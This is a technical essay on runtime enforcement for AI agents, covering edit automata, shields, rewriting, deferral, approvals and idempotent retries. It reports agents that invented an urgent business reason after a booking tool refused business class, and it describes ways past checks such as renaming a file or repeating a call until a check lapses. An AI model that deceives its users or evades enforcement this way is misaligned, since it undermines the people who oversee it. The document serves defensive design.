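Another answer is to limit the amount of change. Khoury and Hallé argue that an enforcer which suppresses actions should remove only those that violate the policy. A simple measure of change is the number of actions that the enforcer inserts, removes or replaces. Bielova and Massacci expected, from the English description of the market, that the output in the third row would be warning, browse, pay for 2, take 2, which replaces one action. The drawn automaton changes two actions, even if the order of paying and taking is ignored,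 and the constructed one removes all four. A limit of one change would exclude both automata.

Counting actions is too crude for agents. Sending totals in place of the customer file counts as one change, but so does sending a blank email or sending the file to the wrong colleague. A useful limit would have to consider each action's arguments. As a step in this direction, Khoury and Hallé suggest that future work could give different insertions and deletions different weights.

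The trouble in the market example arose partly because the policy was in English and the automaton was written by hand. Cassar (2018) points out in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* that anyone who writes an edit automaton directly has to work out both what to enforce and where to suppress or insert actions. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) give a procedure in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* that generates the enforcer from a logical formula. The procedure covers a class of safety properties, and the enforcers it generates only suppress actions. In one example, a server must answer each request before it accepts another, and the enforcer suppresses the extra request without shutting the server down.

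### What an enforcer can't hold or supply

The payment automaton suppresses a payment and later makes that payment itself. Real enforcement points often can't do both. Basin (2012) separated the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, and Khoury and Hallé extended this to four kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Can the enforcer suppress it? | Can the enforcer insert it? | Example |
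|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before handling a request |
| Observable | no | no | the passage of time |

The last example comes from Schneider. A rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but time keeps passing after a program is halted, so his enforcers can't uphold it. A time limit on a held action therefore needs a plan for what happens when the time runs out.

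An enforcer needs more control to hold a program's actions than to halt the program. It can halt the program before a violation if it can suppress the offending action, but to hold actions and release them later, it must be able to suppress and supply every action that leaves the sequence temporarily unacceptable. For example, if a program has to release a resource within a fixed number of steps after acquiring it, Khoury and Hallé find that a monitor can enforce the rule only if it can control every action in between. Similarly, a wrapper around a payment function may be able to refuse a payment but not make it later if the wrapper has no bank credentials of its own.

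Which kind an action belongs to also depends on where the enforcement point is. A wrapper around the mail function can suppress only the emails that go through it. Khoury and Hallé prove that gaining control over an action never shrinks the set of enforceable policies. An enforcer that can only observe actions can enforce only a policy that accepts every sequence. After a violation, it can at most limit the damage, which Cassar classes as runtime adaptation rather than enforcement.

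### When the program waits for an answer

Edit automata also depend on the assumption that the program keeps proposing actions whether or not the earlier ones have run. Ligatti and Reddy, who presented a revised model in 2010, point out that this excludes even a program that reads a line of input and prints it back, because it can't print until the read returns. They describe arbitrary postponement as "normally unrealistic".

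An AI agent usually waits in the same way. It proposes the payment and waits for a result before writing the log entry, but the payment automaton holds the payment until it receives the entry, so neither happens. An agent that proposes both calls in one turn avoids this, because the enforcer receives the log entry before it has to respond.

The enforcer could break the deadlock by inventing a result such as "payment sent", but a real confirmation may include a reference number that only the bank can issue. The agent may also act on the false result by telling the supplier that the money is on its way. Khoury and Hallé quote Ligatti and colleagues on the same difficulty with email. An enforcer can stop an email, but it can't pretend to send one, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to undo the sending.

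Ligatti and Reddy's alternative, the mandatory results automaton, must respond to each incoming action or result with an action or a result before it can receive anything else. It can do less than an edit automaton but more than a truncation automaton. When a program asks to shut down the computer, the automaton can display a confirmation box and pass on the request only if the user clicks OK, which is a simple form of escalation. When a program lists the files in a directory, the automaton can run the command and remove hidden files from the result before returning it. If an enforcer filtered the results of the finance agent's database query in this way, the agent would never receive the personal data.

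The same model suggests another way to enforce the logging rule. The enforcer makes the payment, receives the bank's result, writes the log entry itself, and only then returns the result to the agent. This works if the enforcer has access to the log and the write succeeds. The agent may then write its own entry, so a duplicate must be harmless. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate harmless repetition with a cable-car passenger who shows her ticket twice. Reddy's thesis *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (2009) showed that enforcers that must return results can still uphold more than safety properties, including some policies that require something to happen eventually.

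A policy in Ligatti and Reddy's model can refer to both the enforcer's inputs and its outputs, so it can specify how far the enforcer may change what it receives. Their directory policy requires the enforcer to run the listing and return exactly the filtered result, so returning an empty list would violate it. This closes the gap that Bielova and Massacci found, but someone has to specify the right change for every case.

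### Combining several enforcers

Running several halt-only enforcers together enforces all their policies at once, as Schneider shows. Enforcers that insert or hold actions, however, can interfere with each other.

*Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two enforcers for the media player on Android phones. When an app's screen closes, one enforcer stops the player if it is still playing, and the other releases it so that other apps can use it. Each works correctly alone, but if the release comes first, the command to stop the player fails with an error. An agent's enforcers could similarly block each other if one held each payment until its log entry existed and another held each log entry until it contained the payment's confirmation number.

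Riganelli and colleagues look for such conflicts in advance by analyzing models of the enforcers together, and found some among 25 Android enforcers. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) require their enforcers to be deadlock-free as well as sound and transparent.

### When the program reacts to the enforcer

None of these models was designed for language-model agents, which change their plans in response to what the enforcer does. Soundness still holds, because the proofs cover every sequence of actions that a program might propose, whether the agent retries, changes tactics or follows an attacker's instructions.

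The guarantee still depends on conditions set out by Schneider and by Ligatti and colleagues. The enforcer must monitor every relevant action, including every way of sending a message, and the program must not be able to tamper with the enforcer. An agent with unrestricted shell access could defeat either condition. The enforcer also needs a reliable test of whether a sequence is acceptable, which is easy when it only has to check that a log entry exists but much harder when it relies on a classifier. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets some dangerous actions through. An enforcer built on a classifier like this can guarantee only that its output passed the classifier.

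Transparency guarantees less for agents than for ordinary programs, because its definition takes the proposed actions as fixed, and an agent may change its proposals in response to the enforcer. Suppose an agent plans to pay and then log, and the payment automaton holds the payment and reports that it is pending. The agent may decide that the call has failed and propose the payment again. The sequence is now pay, pay, so the automaton halts the agent, although the original plan was acceptable. The automaton still meets the definition of transparency, since it didn't alter an acceptable sequence, but its response to the first payment led the agent to propose an unacceptable one.

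Interventions can also make an agent's work worse without causing a violation, as warnings did for most of the models in Elkoussy and Perez's experiments. A team therefore can't determine from a proof of transparency whether an enforcer leaves well-behaved agents undisturbed. To find out, the team has to run the same tasks with and without the enforcer and compare the results.

Inserting actions is also riskier for office agents than for industrial machines. Lanotte and colleagues infected the controllers of a simulated water-treatment system with five kinds of malware and tested enforcers on them. When a controller can't issue a correct command, the enforcer issues one itself. This is possible because the controllers work in repeating cycles and the designers can derive the correct behavior from the physics of the plant. Designers rarely have such a specification for what an office agent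 should do next, so an enforcer that inserts actions on its own should insert only those with a fixed form, such as a log entry.

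## Narrowing an action without changing what it is for

When an enforcement point narrows an action, it substitutes a modified version that the agent didn't propose. Because this version is based on the agent's proposal, the designer doesn't have to work out what the agent should do next, only which parts of the proposal may change and which are essential to its purpose. In the finance manager's email, the attachment may change, but the partner still has to receive the quarterly results.

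### Ways to make an action smaller

The most direct way to narrow an action is to change its arguments. If an agent addresses an internal memo to 40 people and three of them work outside the company, software can remove those three. If an agent working for a sales representative queries the whole customer table, software can add a filter that returns only that representative's customers. However, a filter can change what a result means. An agent that adds up the filtered rows without knowing about the filter will report one person's sales as the company's.

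Software can also leave the arguments unchanged and reduce what the call can reach. Errico describes a calendar tool that holds administrator access to a company's whole Google Workspace, so an attacker who hijacks a scheduling request can also get into email and files. In his specification, the checking system issues a narrow credential for each action. This suits shell scripts, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. But a script may do part of its work before it reaches something the credential doesn't cover, so the method is safest for work that someone can interrupt and repeat.

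A cap limits a quantity, such as rows, messages or money. An agent that asked for 10,000 search results can usually still work with 100. But paying $500 of a $900 invoice leaves it partly unpaid and muddles the supplier's records, so it is better to block or escalate a payment over the limit. A cap also has to apply to a running total. Otherwise an agent whose $900 transfer was cut to $500 can send the other $400 separately.

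Isolation lets an action run where it can do little damage. In an example from Anthropic's guide to hooks in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude, a hook intercepts each file write and adds "/sandbox" to the front of the path, so the file goes into a separate folder. A rehearsal has no lasting effect. For example, software can run a deletion inside a database transaction, count the deleted rows, and then undo the deletion. The count might show that a request to clean up test data would delete 40,000 live orders. Since a rehearsal doesn't do the user's work, the real deletion still needs its own verdict.

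Software can also replace an agent's action with a preset corrective one, or remove unsafe options before the agent chooses. Researchers in AI control, who study how to get useful work from a model that may be working against its users, have tested revising or replacing such a model's output instead of blocking it.

### Substituting a corrective action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and one or more enforcement actions. For example, the trigger might be a money transfer that the agent is about to make, and the check might be whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If the check is true, the software applies the enforcement action, which can be any of these four:

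- "stop" ends the task.
- "user_inspection" asks the user whether to proceed.
- "llm_self_examine" tells the model which rule it broke and has it plan another action.
- "invoke_action" runs an action that the rule's author specified.

Only "invoke_action" can narrow an action. The language has no operation for editing one argument of the agent's own call, so to remove a recipient from an email, the rule's author has to specify a replacement action.

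A fixed correction works well when the same correction is right every time. For example, when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 meters away, one rule for a self-driving car sets the car's following distance to 10 meters, its yielding distance to 15 and its overtaking distance to 20. The car still drives to the same destination, but more cautiously.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. In the driving simulator, the car obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios that had previously led to violations. In one of those scenarios, the car had been stuck behind a stationary vehicle, so the corrections could help it finish a journey as well as keep it safe. In tests with agents that write code, the hand-written rules caught more than 90% of risky programs.

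In the third setting, where an agent controlled a household robot, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories. One of these was breakage, which had occurred in 79% of the relevant tasks without the rules. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. The rules that Wang and colleagues print for the robot and the code agent use "stop" and "user_inspection" rather than a corrective action. The evidence for corrective actions therefore comes mainly from the eight driving scenarios, where engineers already knew what a safer version of each maneuver looked like.

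Evaluating a rule's conditions adds little delay. It took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds per task.

### Removing unsafe options before the agent chooses

The idea of removing unsafe options in advance comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield, which designers compute beforehand from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions at each step. A post-posed shield lets the program choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Both types should interfere only when safety requires it, which is close to the transparency that Ligatti and colleagues require of an enforcer.

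A shield has to plan ahead. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield must make it brake while there is still room to stop, which means ruling out every action that would make a crash unavoidable.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives a formula for removing options. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the program chooses action *a* in situation *s*, and let S(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the action is safe and 0 if it isn't. The shielded probability is:

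π(*a*|*s*) × S(*s*, *a*) / Z

Z is the total probability of the safe actions, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a program gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first is unsafe. The shielded probabilities are 0%, 60% and 40%. If no action is safe, Z is zero and a default policy takes over. For an office agent, that policy would normally be to refuse. The formula assumes that S is accurate. A shield that wrongly labels an action unsafe removes it, even if it was the best one available.

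When a shield replaces an action after the program has chosen it, several replacements may be safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds this kind of shield, called post-posed, by taking one of the actions that a preemptive shield would allow, preferably the program's own choice if it is among them. The safety rule doesn't determine which of the other allowed actions would be most useful.

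According to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), programs that train with a shield learn to do well within its limits, whereas a shield added after training may conflict with the strategy the program has already learned and harm its performance more. A company that adds checks to a ready-made language model is adding its shield after training, so it has another reason to compare the agent's results with and without the checks.

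#### MENTOR's prompt shield and token shield

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts shields to language-model agents that follow written procedures, such as a company's travel rules. Before any task begins, a language model translates these procedures into formal rules about the order of tool calls and the values of their arguments. Software then maps the ways a session could unfold and marks which calls are unsafe and which are "progressing" at each point. A call is unsafe if it would leave no way to finish the task within the rules, and progressing if it helps complete something the agent still has to do.

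In one test task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The manual allows business class on flights under six hours only for an urgent business need, and the user hasn't mentioned one. Agents without a shield often tried to book business class anyway, and when the booking tool rejected the request, they invented an urgent reason.

The prompt shield blocks the call and returns the rule that the call broke, along with a repaired call. Here, the repaired call is the same booking with the class changed to economy. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, finds the new value while keeping the route fixed. The agent still has to submit the repaired call, so this is a form of blocking with feedback. If the rules excluded only business class, a repair that chose first class would also satisfy them.

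The token shield acts while the model is writing the call. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The shield sets the probability of unsafe tokens to zero, raises the probability of tokens that lead to a progressing call, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives 80% to "business", which is unsafe, 15% to "economy", which leads to a progressing call, and 5% to everything else. With the boost of 0.5 that Anand and colleagues used, the weights become 0, 0.65 and 0.05, so "economy" ends up with about 93%. The boost grows each time the agent fails to make the progressing call.

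Masking each argument separately can still produce an unsafe call. An email tool might allow the partner's address, because the partner may receive totals, and the customer file, because a colleague may receive it. An email that sends the file to the partner would then break the rule even though each value is permitted. MENTOR therefore evaluates the finished call again before running it.

Anand and colleagues estimated how often an agent would complete a task correctly five times out of five. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

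| Agent model and test | No shield | AgentSpec | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, company operations | 51 | 62 | 72 | 57 |
| Gemma 4, retail | 16 | 19 | 40 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1, banking | 0 | not tested | 76 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6, banking | 82 | not tested | 90 | 84 |

Each test had about 40 to 60 tasks, and most of the standard errors are between 5 and 7 percentage points. The prompt shield's 10-point lead over AgentSpec in company operations could be due to chance, but its 21-point lead in retail is less likely to be. The repaired calls probably account for part of the retail lead. In the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 of those runs the agent never booked a flight. AgentSpec also used fixed keywords to read tool outputs, while MENTOR used a language model.

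The prompt shield worked better than the token shield for most agents, but the token shield helped Llama 3.1, a small, older model, on some tests where it failed to act on written advice. The token shield needs access to the model's token probabilities, and developers have to rebuild it for each model's tool-call format. Both shields depend on the translated rules, which Anand and colleagues don't guarantee to be correct, and neither can correct what an agent writes to a person.

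### Rewriting the customer-file email

A rewrite is a function *f* that takes a proposed action *a* and the session's context *C*, and returns either a new action or nothing. Besides being sound (its output obeys the policy) and transparent (it leaves acceptable actions alone), it should meet two conditions:

- Applying *f* a second time changes nothing, so *f*(*f*(*a*, *C*), *C*) = *f*(*a*, *C*).
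- The parts of the action that carry its purpose stay the same.

The condition on repeated use is easy to overlook. A hook that added "/sandbox" to the start of every path, even those that already had it, would move a file one folder deeper each time the agent repeated the call.

The policy that applies to the finance manager's email forbids sending personal data outside the company. The attachment and the message text can change, but the recipient, the quarter and the sales totals have to stay because the email's purpose depends on them.

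| Part of the email | Proposed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | the partner | the partner |
| Subject | quarterly results | quarterly results |
| Message | describes the attached customer list | fixed text describing the totals |
| Attachment | 5,000 rows with names, addresses, phone numbers and sales | 33 rows of sales by region and month |

The function discards the names, addresses and phone numbers, then adds up sales by region and month. Twelve regions and three months would give 36 rows. But one region has only three customers, so its total would come close to revealing what each of them spent. The function merges that region with a neighboring one, which leaves 33 rows. It also replaces the message, because the agent's text would describe an attachment that isn't there and might contain customers' names.

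The function tests the new email before returning it. Every column must be on an approved list, every row must cover at least ten customers, and the sales must add up to the same total as in the original file. The last test protects the purpose of the email, since an empty sheet would pass the other two.

The decision point then evaluates the rewritten email as if the agent had proposed it. The function's own tests cover only the rule it was written for, so this second evaluation checks all the others, such as a limit on outside emails or a block on the partner's domain. It can also reveal a problem with the policy. Errico's sample rule, for example, would reject the totals too, because the agent has already read the customer table. The policy needs an exception for attachments that the function produced, and the decision point should recognize them by a digital fingerprint of the file. If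 it recognized them by name, the agent could get the customer file through by renaming it.

Some systems skip the second evaluation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which blocks flagged calls and gives the agent feedback. If a call would change data, the agent can revise it up to twice. If the check flags both the original call and the first revision, the second revision runs without a check, which prevents a mistaken check from blocking the agent indefinitely. In telephone-support tasks, JevAct raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts by an average of 16.9 percentage points. It would not adequately protect the customer file, because an agent that proposed the same email three times would send it.

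After the email goes out, the enforcement point notifies the agent that the partner received regional totals but not the customer file, because of the rule on personal data. The agent can then give the manager an accurate report.

Sometimes no rewrite preserves the action's purpose. If the manager had asked the agent to send the partner a customer list for a joint mailing, totals would be useless, and the function should return nothing. The enforcement point would then refuse the email and give the reason. Software can't reliably infer a purpose from an email alone, so the policy's author has to describe which requests the rewrite is for. A language model could compare each request with that description, but it would sometimes be wrong.

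### How a rewrite goes wrong

A rewrite can be safe but useless. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write rules from short guidelines. For a guideline against pouring liquids in ways that cause harm, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. For the car, it wrote a rule that forced a sudden stop whenever an obstacle came within five meters. Both rules would pass a test suite that contained only dangerous cases. The team also needs to test harmless tasks that the agent should still complete, and to check that each rewrite still serves the action's purpose, as the matching sales total did.

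Another failure is that the agent may believe its original action ran. The mail server's reply, "message sent", is true of either version of the email. An agent that sees only this reply will tell the manager that the partner has the customer list, and may write to the partner about phone numbers that weren't in the attachment. In Anthropic's sandbox example, the tool's result names the folder where the file was written. Without that information, an agent that couldn't find its file might write it again with a shell command that the hook doesn't cover. The reverse mistake is also possible. In *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor had logged a hook's rewrite but written the original content.

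Two rewrites can also conflict. In Claude Code, a hook's rewrite replaces the whole input of a tool call, and matching hooks run in parallel. According to Anthropic's hooks guide, if several hooks rewrite the same call, Claude Code doesn't merge their changes or guarantee which version runs. Suppose one hook replaces the customer file with totals while another adds the compliance archive as a recipient. If the second hook's version runs, the partner still gets the customer file. Anthropic advises against having more than one hook rewrite the same tool's input. A single function can instead apply both changes in a fixed order, and the decision point can check the result.

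A reviewer may also approve one version of an action while the system runs another. In Claude Code's auto mode, a server reviews each tool call as Claude wrote it, and a hook may then change the call. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, Claude Code can deny the changed call if the hook returned no permission decision, because the server reviewed the earlier input. Without this safeguard, a faulty or malicious hook could replace a harmless command with a dangerous one after the review.

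In some sessions, including those in the terminal with a direct connection to Anthropic's service, the denial includes an explanation of the problem, and Claude can propose the changed call itself, which the server then reviews. If Claude repeats the changed input exactly in its next response, the hook still runs and can deny the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so any call that runs uses the text the server reviewed. In these sessions, Anthropic exempts many hooks that run as shell commands, so they can usually change file edits and shell commands without causing a denial.

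People who approve actions need the same protection. If software changes the attachment after the finance manager approves the email, the partner receives something the manager never saw. The rewrite should therefore come before the approval, and any later change should cancel the approval. The Agent SDK lets a hook combine a rewrite with the decision "ask", which shows the user the changed input.

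## Deferring an action and resuming it safely

Narrowing works when the checking system has enough information to identify a safe version of an action. If a deciding fact is missing, such as whether the contract with the partner covers customer data, the system can hold the action and decide later. The action may then wait for minutes or days, and the system has to make sure the action is still safe when it runs and runs only once.

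### Waiting for a fact or asking a person

Errico reserves deferral for actions whose risk the decision point can't yet assess. In one example, an agent starts to replace login credentials outside the usual maintenance window. The user's request is ambiguous, and nothing earlier in the session explains the timing. Blocking the action might stop legitimate maintenance, but allowing it might let an attack through.

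Under AARM, a system must defer an action in any of these situations:

- A rule refers to information that the session doesn't contain yet.
- Two rules with the same priority give conflicting answers.
- The decision point calculates a confidence score, and the score is below a threshold that the organization has set.

A system can defer an action until missing information arrives, but if the reason for deferring is a conflict or a low confidence score, it may not be clear what to wait for. Two conflicting rules will probably still conflict an hour later, and a confidence score doesn't identify the fact that would raise it. If nobody can name something that would change the decision, waiting only delays blocking or escalating the action.

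Errico allows a person to help resolve a deferral, which somewhat blurs the line between deferral and escalation. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also lists escalating to a human and deferring until a condition holds as separate responses. One practical difference is how many actions one answer can cover. The data owner's answer about the contract can release every held email to the same partner, whereas an approval should cover only the action that the approver saw.

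### The life of a held action

Suppose the finance manager's agent proposes the customer-file email at 2 p.m., and the system defers it. The email then goes through seven steps:

1. **Record it.** The system stores the exact email and the reason for holding it. In the system that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes, each record contains the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that matches the request to its record. Errico also requires the record to preserve who the action was for and what permissions they had.
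2. **State what would release it.** Here the condition is that the data owner has entered an answer about the contract. Software can test that, but it couldn't test "when the situation is clearer".
3. **Set a deadline.** If no answer arrives by 5 p.m., the system denies the email. Errico makes denial the default and forbids a system to run an action because its time has run out.
4. **Hold whatever depends on it.** If the agent wants to record the email's delivery number in the customer database, that update has to wait too. Unrelated work should continue. Errico also requires a limit on how many actions a session can have on hold, after which the system denies further actions.
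5. **Decide again.** When the answer arrives, the decision point evaluates the email against the current policy and the current data.
6. **Execute it once.** If the verdict is now "allow", the enforcement point sends the email and makes sure that a crash or a repeated request doesn't send it again.
7. **Report the outcome.** The system adds a second record with the final decision and informs the agent.

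Dependence can be hard to detect. Errico defines a dependent action as one that needs the held action's output, but order can matter even when no output passes between two actions. For example, deleting the customer file after proposing the email would leave the email without its attachment. The system can avoid this by storing a copy of the attachment or by holding the deletion.

The agent also needs an immediate result stating that the email is on hold and that it should not propose it again.

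The record of a deferred action must survive a restart of the software that holds it. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested this by wiping a running process's memory partway through a task. In 72 matched pairs of runs, agents recovered in every run where the interface kept durable state and in none where it didn't.

### When the agent can find the evidence itself

Sometimes the agent can find the missing fact itself. ECLoop, which Xu and colleagues used to raise coding agents' success rates, holds an edit until the agent has looked at the relevant code.

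Before the task starts, a language model reads the bug report and the structure of the project, and proposes conditions such as "inspect the callers before editing the function". ECLoop translates each condition into something that ordinary software can check, and discards any it can't translate. When the agent proposes to edit a function, ECLoop looks up the function's callers and searches the log of the run for evidence that the agent opened them. If it finds no evidence for some callers, it holds the edit and lists them. The agent can still read and search without restriction, so it can open the callers it missed.

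ECLoop doesn't release the original edit afterwards. The agent has to propose an edit again, and may propose a different one after reading the callers. The hold is therefore similar to a block with feedback, except that the feedback specifies evidence that software can verify.

After three holds on the same target, ECLoop lets the edit through and records which conditions it failed to meet. On 500 test tasks, a simple agent program using GPT-5-mini solved 68 with ECLoop that it had failed without it, and failed 9 that it had solved without it. Xu and colleagues trace such failures to cases where the agent used up its three holds and a poorly supported edit went ahead. Letting the edit through is tolerable for code, because a developer can revert it before anyone uses it, but the system should deny a payment after the last hold.

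Part of the improvement came from holding edits. On a sample of 100 tasks, the full system solved 68. When Xu and colleagues kept the list of missing evidence but stopped holding edits, the system solved 58. When they held edits but removed the running guidance, it solved 63. ECLoop can verify only that the agent opened the relevant code, so an agent that misreads a caller still passes the check.

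### Approvals and budgets in AADP

Saha's rules for actions awaiting a person's approval address many of the same problems as deferral. In an example from the August draft, an agent requests a €4,000 transfer. The decision point returns "propose" and creates an approval record with a deadline. Before asking for approval, it must check that the amount and other arguments are within policy, so that nobody spends time approving a transfer the system would reject.

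The record can change from pending to approved, denied or expired. The change to "approved" must be a single indivisible step, so that two people clicking at the same moment can't create two approvals and a click after the deadline has no effect.

After a transfer is approved, the enforcement point still has to send a new request that refers to the approval before the transfer can run. The decision point checks that the approval is granted, unexpired, unused and for an equivalent action. If any check fails, it treats the request as having no approval. Implementers should interpret "equivalent" strictly, because comparing only the payees would let an approval for €4,000 cover a transfer of €9,000.

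The decision point then evaluates the transfer again in full. If an administrator has stopped all agent actions in the meantime, the answer is a denial despite the approval. The decision uses up the approval, so one click can't authorize a second transfer. The new request also needs a new identifier, because AADP answers a repeated identifier with its original verdict, and the transfer would stay at "propose" forever. (Saha also allows the decision point to start the second evaluation itself as soon as someone approves. The reference implementation supports only this form.)

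A "permit" verdict reserves money from any budget that applies. Suppose the daily limit is €10,000 and an enforcement point obtains two permits for €4,000 each but never reports what happened. The system has set aside €8,000, so it denies a third €4,000 transfer even though no money has moved. A faulty or hostile program could block a company's payments for the day this way.

Saha's remedy is a deadline on the permit. If the deadline passes without a report, the decision point must record the expiry, cancel the permit and release the reservation. But if the enforcement point made the transfer and crashed before reporting it, the release makes €4,000 count as available when it has already been spent. A team should therefore compare expired permits with the bank's records.

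### Why the target has to help

A single-use permit can't ensure that the bank moves the money only once, because the transfer happens in the bank's own system.

Suppose the enforcement point sends the transfer and crashes before it receives a reply. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have made the transfer and the reply was lost. Retrying is right in the first case but pays the supplier twice in the second. Wang points out that better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice when both cases look the same to the agent.

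Saha forbids a retry, even under a new permit, unless the enforcement point can establish that the transfer did not take effect. Otherwise the enforcement point must report "timeout", meaning that it attempted the action but the result is unknown, and leave the matter to the bank's system or a human operator.

The bank can help by offering a way to look up the transfer, which reveals what happened. It can also make a retry harmless by accepting an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action however many times the request arrives. The process works like this:

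1. The enforcement point derives the key from the permit's identifier and sends it with the transfer.
2. The bank makes the transfer and stores the key with the result, in a single database transaction.
3. If a request with the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money.

The key must stay the same across retries. If the enforcement point obtained a new permit and derived a new key from it, the bank would treat the retry as a new transfer. The bank also has to store keys for longer than any retry might take, which could be days if an action can wait that long.

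Wang measured the benefit with three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Each pair of runs had the same task, model and failure, and differed only in the tool's interface. When the tool's reply was lost after the action had taken effect, interfaces with protections such as idempotency reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). Wang caused every failure deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often duplicates occur in normal use.

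In August, none of the enforcement points written for Saha's reference implementation passed such a key to the target. If a target doesn't accept keys, as may be true of a mail server, someone has to check the sent messages before trying again.

### Claude Code's "defer" round trip

Claude Code lets a hook defer a tool call when another program runs it in the background, without a terminal. (In interactive sessions, or when Claude makes several calls at once, it ignores the verdict.) The typical use in Anthropic's hooks reference is a question for a user who isn't at a terminal:

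1. Claude calls AskUserQuestion, a tool for multiple-choice questions, and the hook runs before the tool does.
2. The hook returns "defer". The tool doesn't run, Claude's turn ends with the stop reason "tool_deferred", and the pending call stays in the saved session.
3. The calling program reads the call's identifier, tool name and input from the result. It shows the question in its own interface and waits for an answer.
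4. The program resumes the session by its identifier, and the same call triggers the hook again.
5. The hook returns "allow" and adds the answer to the call's input. The tool runs, and Claude continues.

A company could use the same process for the customer-file email. The calling program would ask the data owner the question about the contract. When the action is resumed, the hook would read the answer and return "allow" or "deny".

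Claude Code stores the deferred call and allows a second decision on it, but the calling program has to handle most of the rest. Deferrals have no timeout, and a hook can return "defer" every time the session resumes. By default, Claude Code deletes the saved session after 30 days. To enforce a three-hour deadline, the program has to run its own timer, then resume the session with a hook that returns "deny" so that Claude receives the outcome. A deferral also ends the whole turn, which stops unrelated work in that session. Errico's specification is meant to avoid this.

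A deferred call may not run when the program resumes the run. If the program sends a new prompt while the hook is still deferring the call, Claude answers the prompt without the tool's result and doesn't run the call. If the tool is no longer available, perhaps because its server is disconnected, the hook doesn't run, and the program has to restore the tool or explicitly drop the call. Claude Code also starts the resumed run with the permission settings of a new run, apart from a special case for planning mode, so the program has to set any other non-default settings again.

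### When the world changes during the wait

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval is no longer valid. The proposed controller decides again before each action and after any relevant change, so the company could find the problem before the payment is due.

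Most changes matter less than that one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to check for changes just before an action takes effect. The first blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. The second blocks it if the version number of the record the agent read has changed. The third tests only the conditions that make the action safe. In one example, an agent has read a data snapshot at version 17 and is about to promote it to active use.

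| Change before the promotion | Any-change check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | block | block | block |
| An audit field changes (version 18) | block | block | allow |
| A note changes elsewhere (still version 17) | block | allow | allow |
| **Harmless changes blocked in the whole test** | **100%** | **80%** | **0%** |

The test covered sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. Zheng and colleagues ran 3,520 trials of each check. They inserted any change at the worst moment, which was between the check and the write if there was a gap. With no check, 45.5% of the trials ended in an unsafe write. Each of the three checks reduced that to zero for the dangers it was designed to catch.

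In half of the 3,200 trials with a change, the change made the action unsafe. Zheng and colleagues set that proportion in advance, so a team has to measure the real rate in its own records. For example, a customer record might change at random about once every two hours, with one change in ten affecting whether an email is safe. During a 20-minute wait, the record would have about a 15% chance of changing and less than a 2% chance of changing in a way that affects the email's safety. A version check would block about 15 emails in 100, and at least 13 of those blocks would be unnecessary.

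The condition check can test only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their conditions left out, such as an approval that expired after the agent read the record. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three and missed the other two because the change was in another table. For an irreversible action, the version check's extra blocks may be worth accepting until the team trusts its list of conditions.

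Where the second decision happens also matters. In one arrangement, software asked a separate authorization service for permission and then wrote to the database. If someone revoked the permission between those two steps, the write still went through. This happened in 9.1% of the trials. When changes arrived at random times instead, unsafe writes never exceeded 0.5% of attempts. Deciding again when the action resumes therefore shortens the risky period from the whole wait to a fraction of a second, but removing it entirely requires the target to test the condition and make the change in a single step.

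The enforcement point should record version numbers itself. When the version check used the number a language model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because a wrong number sometimes matched the changed record's version. No decisions led to an unsafe write when the check used the number the software had recorded when the agent read the data.

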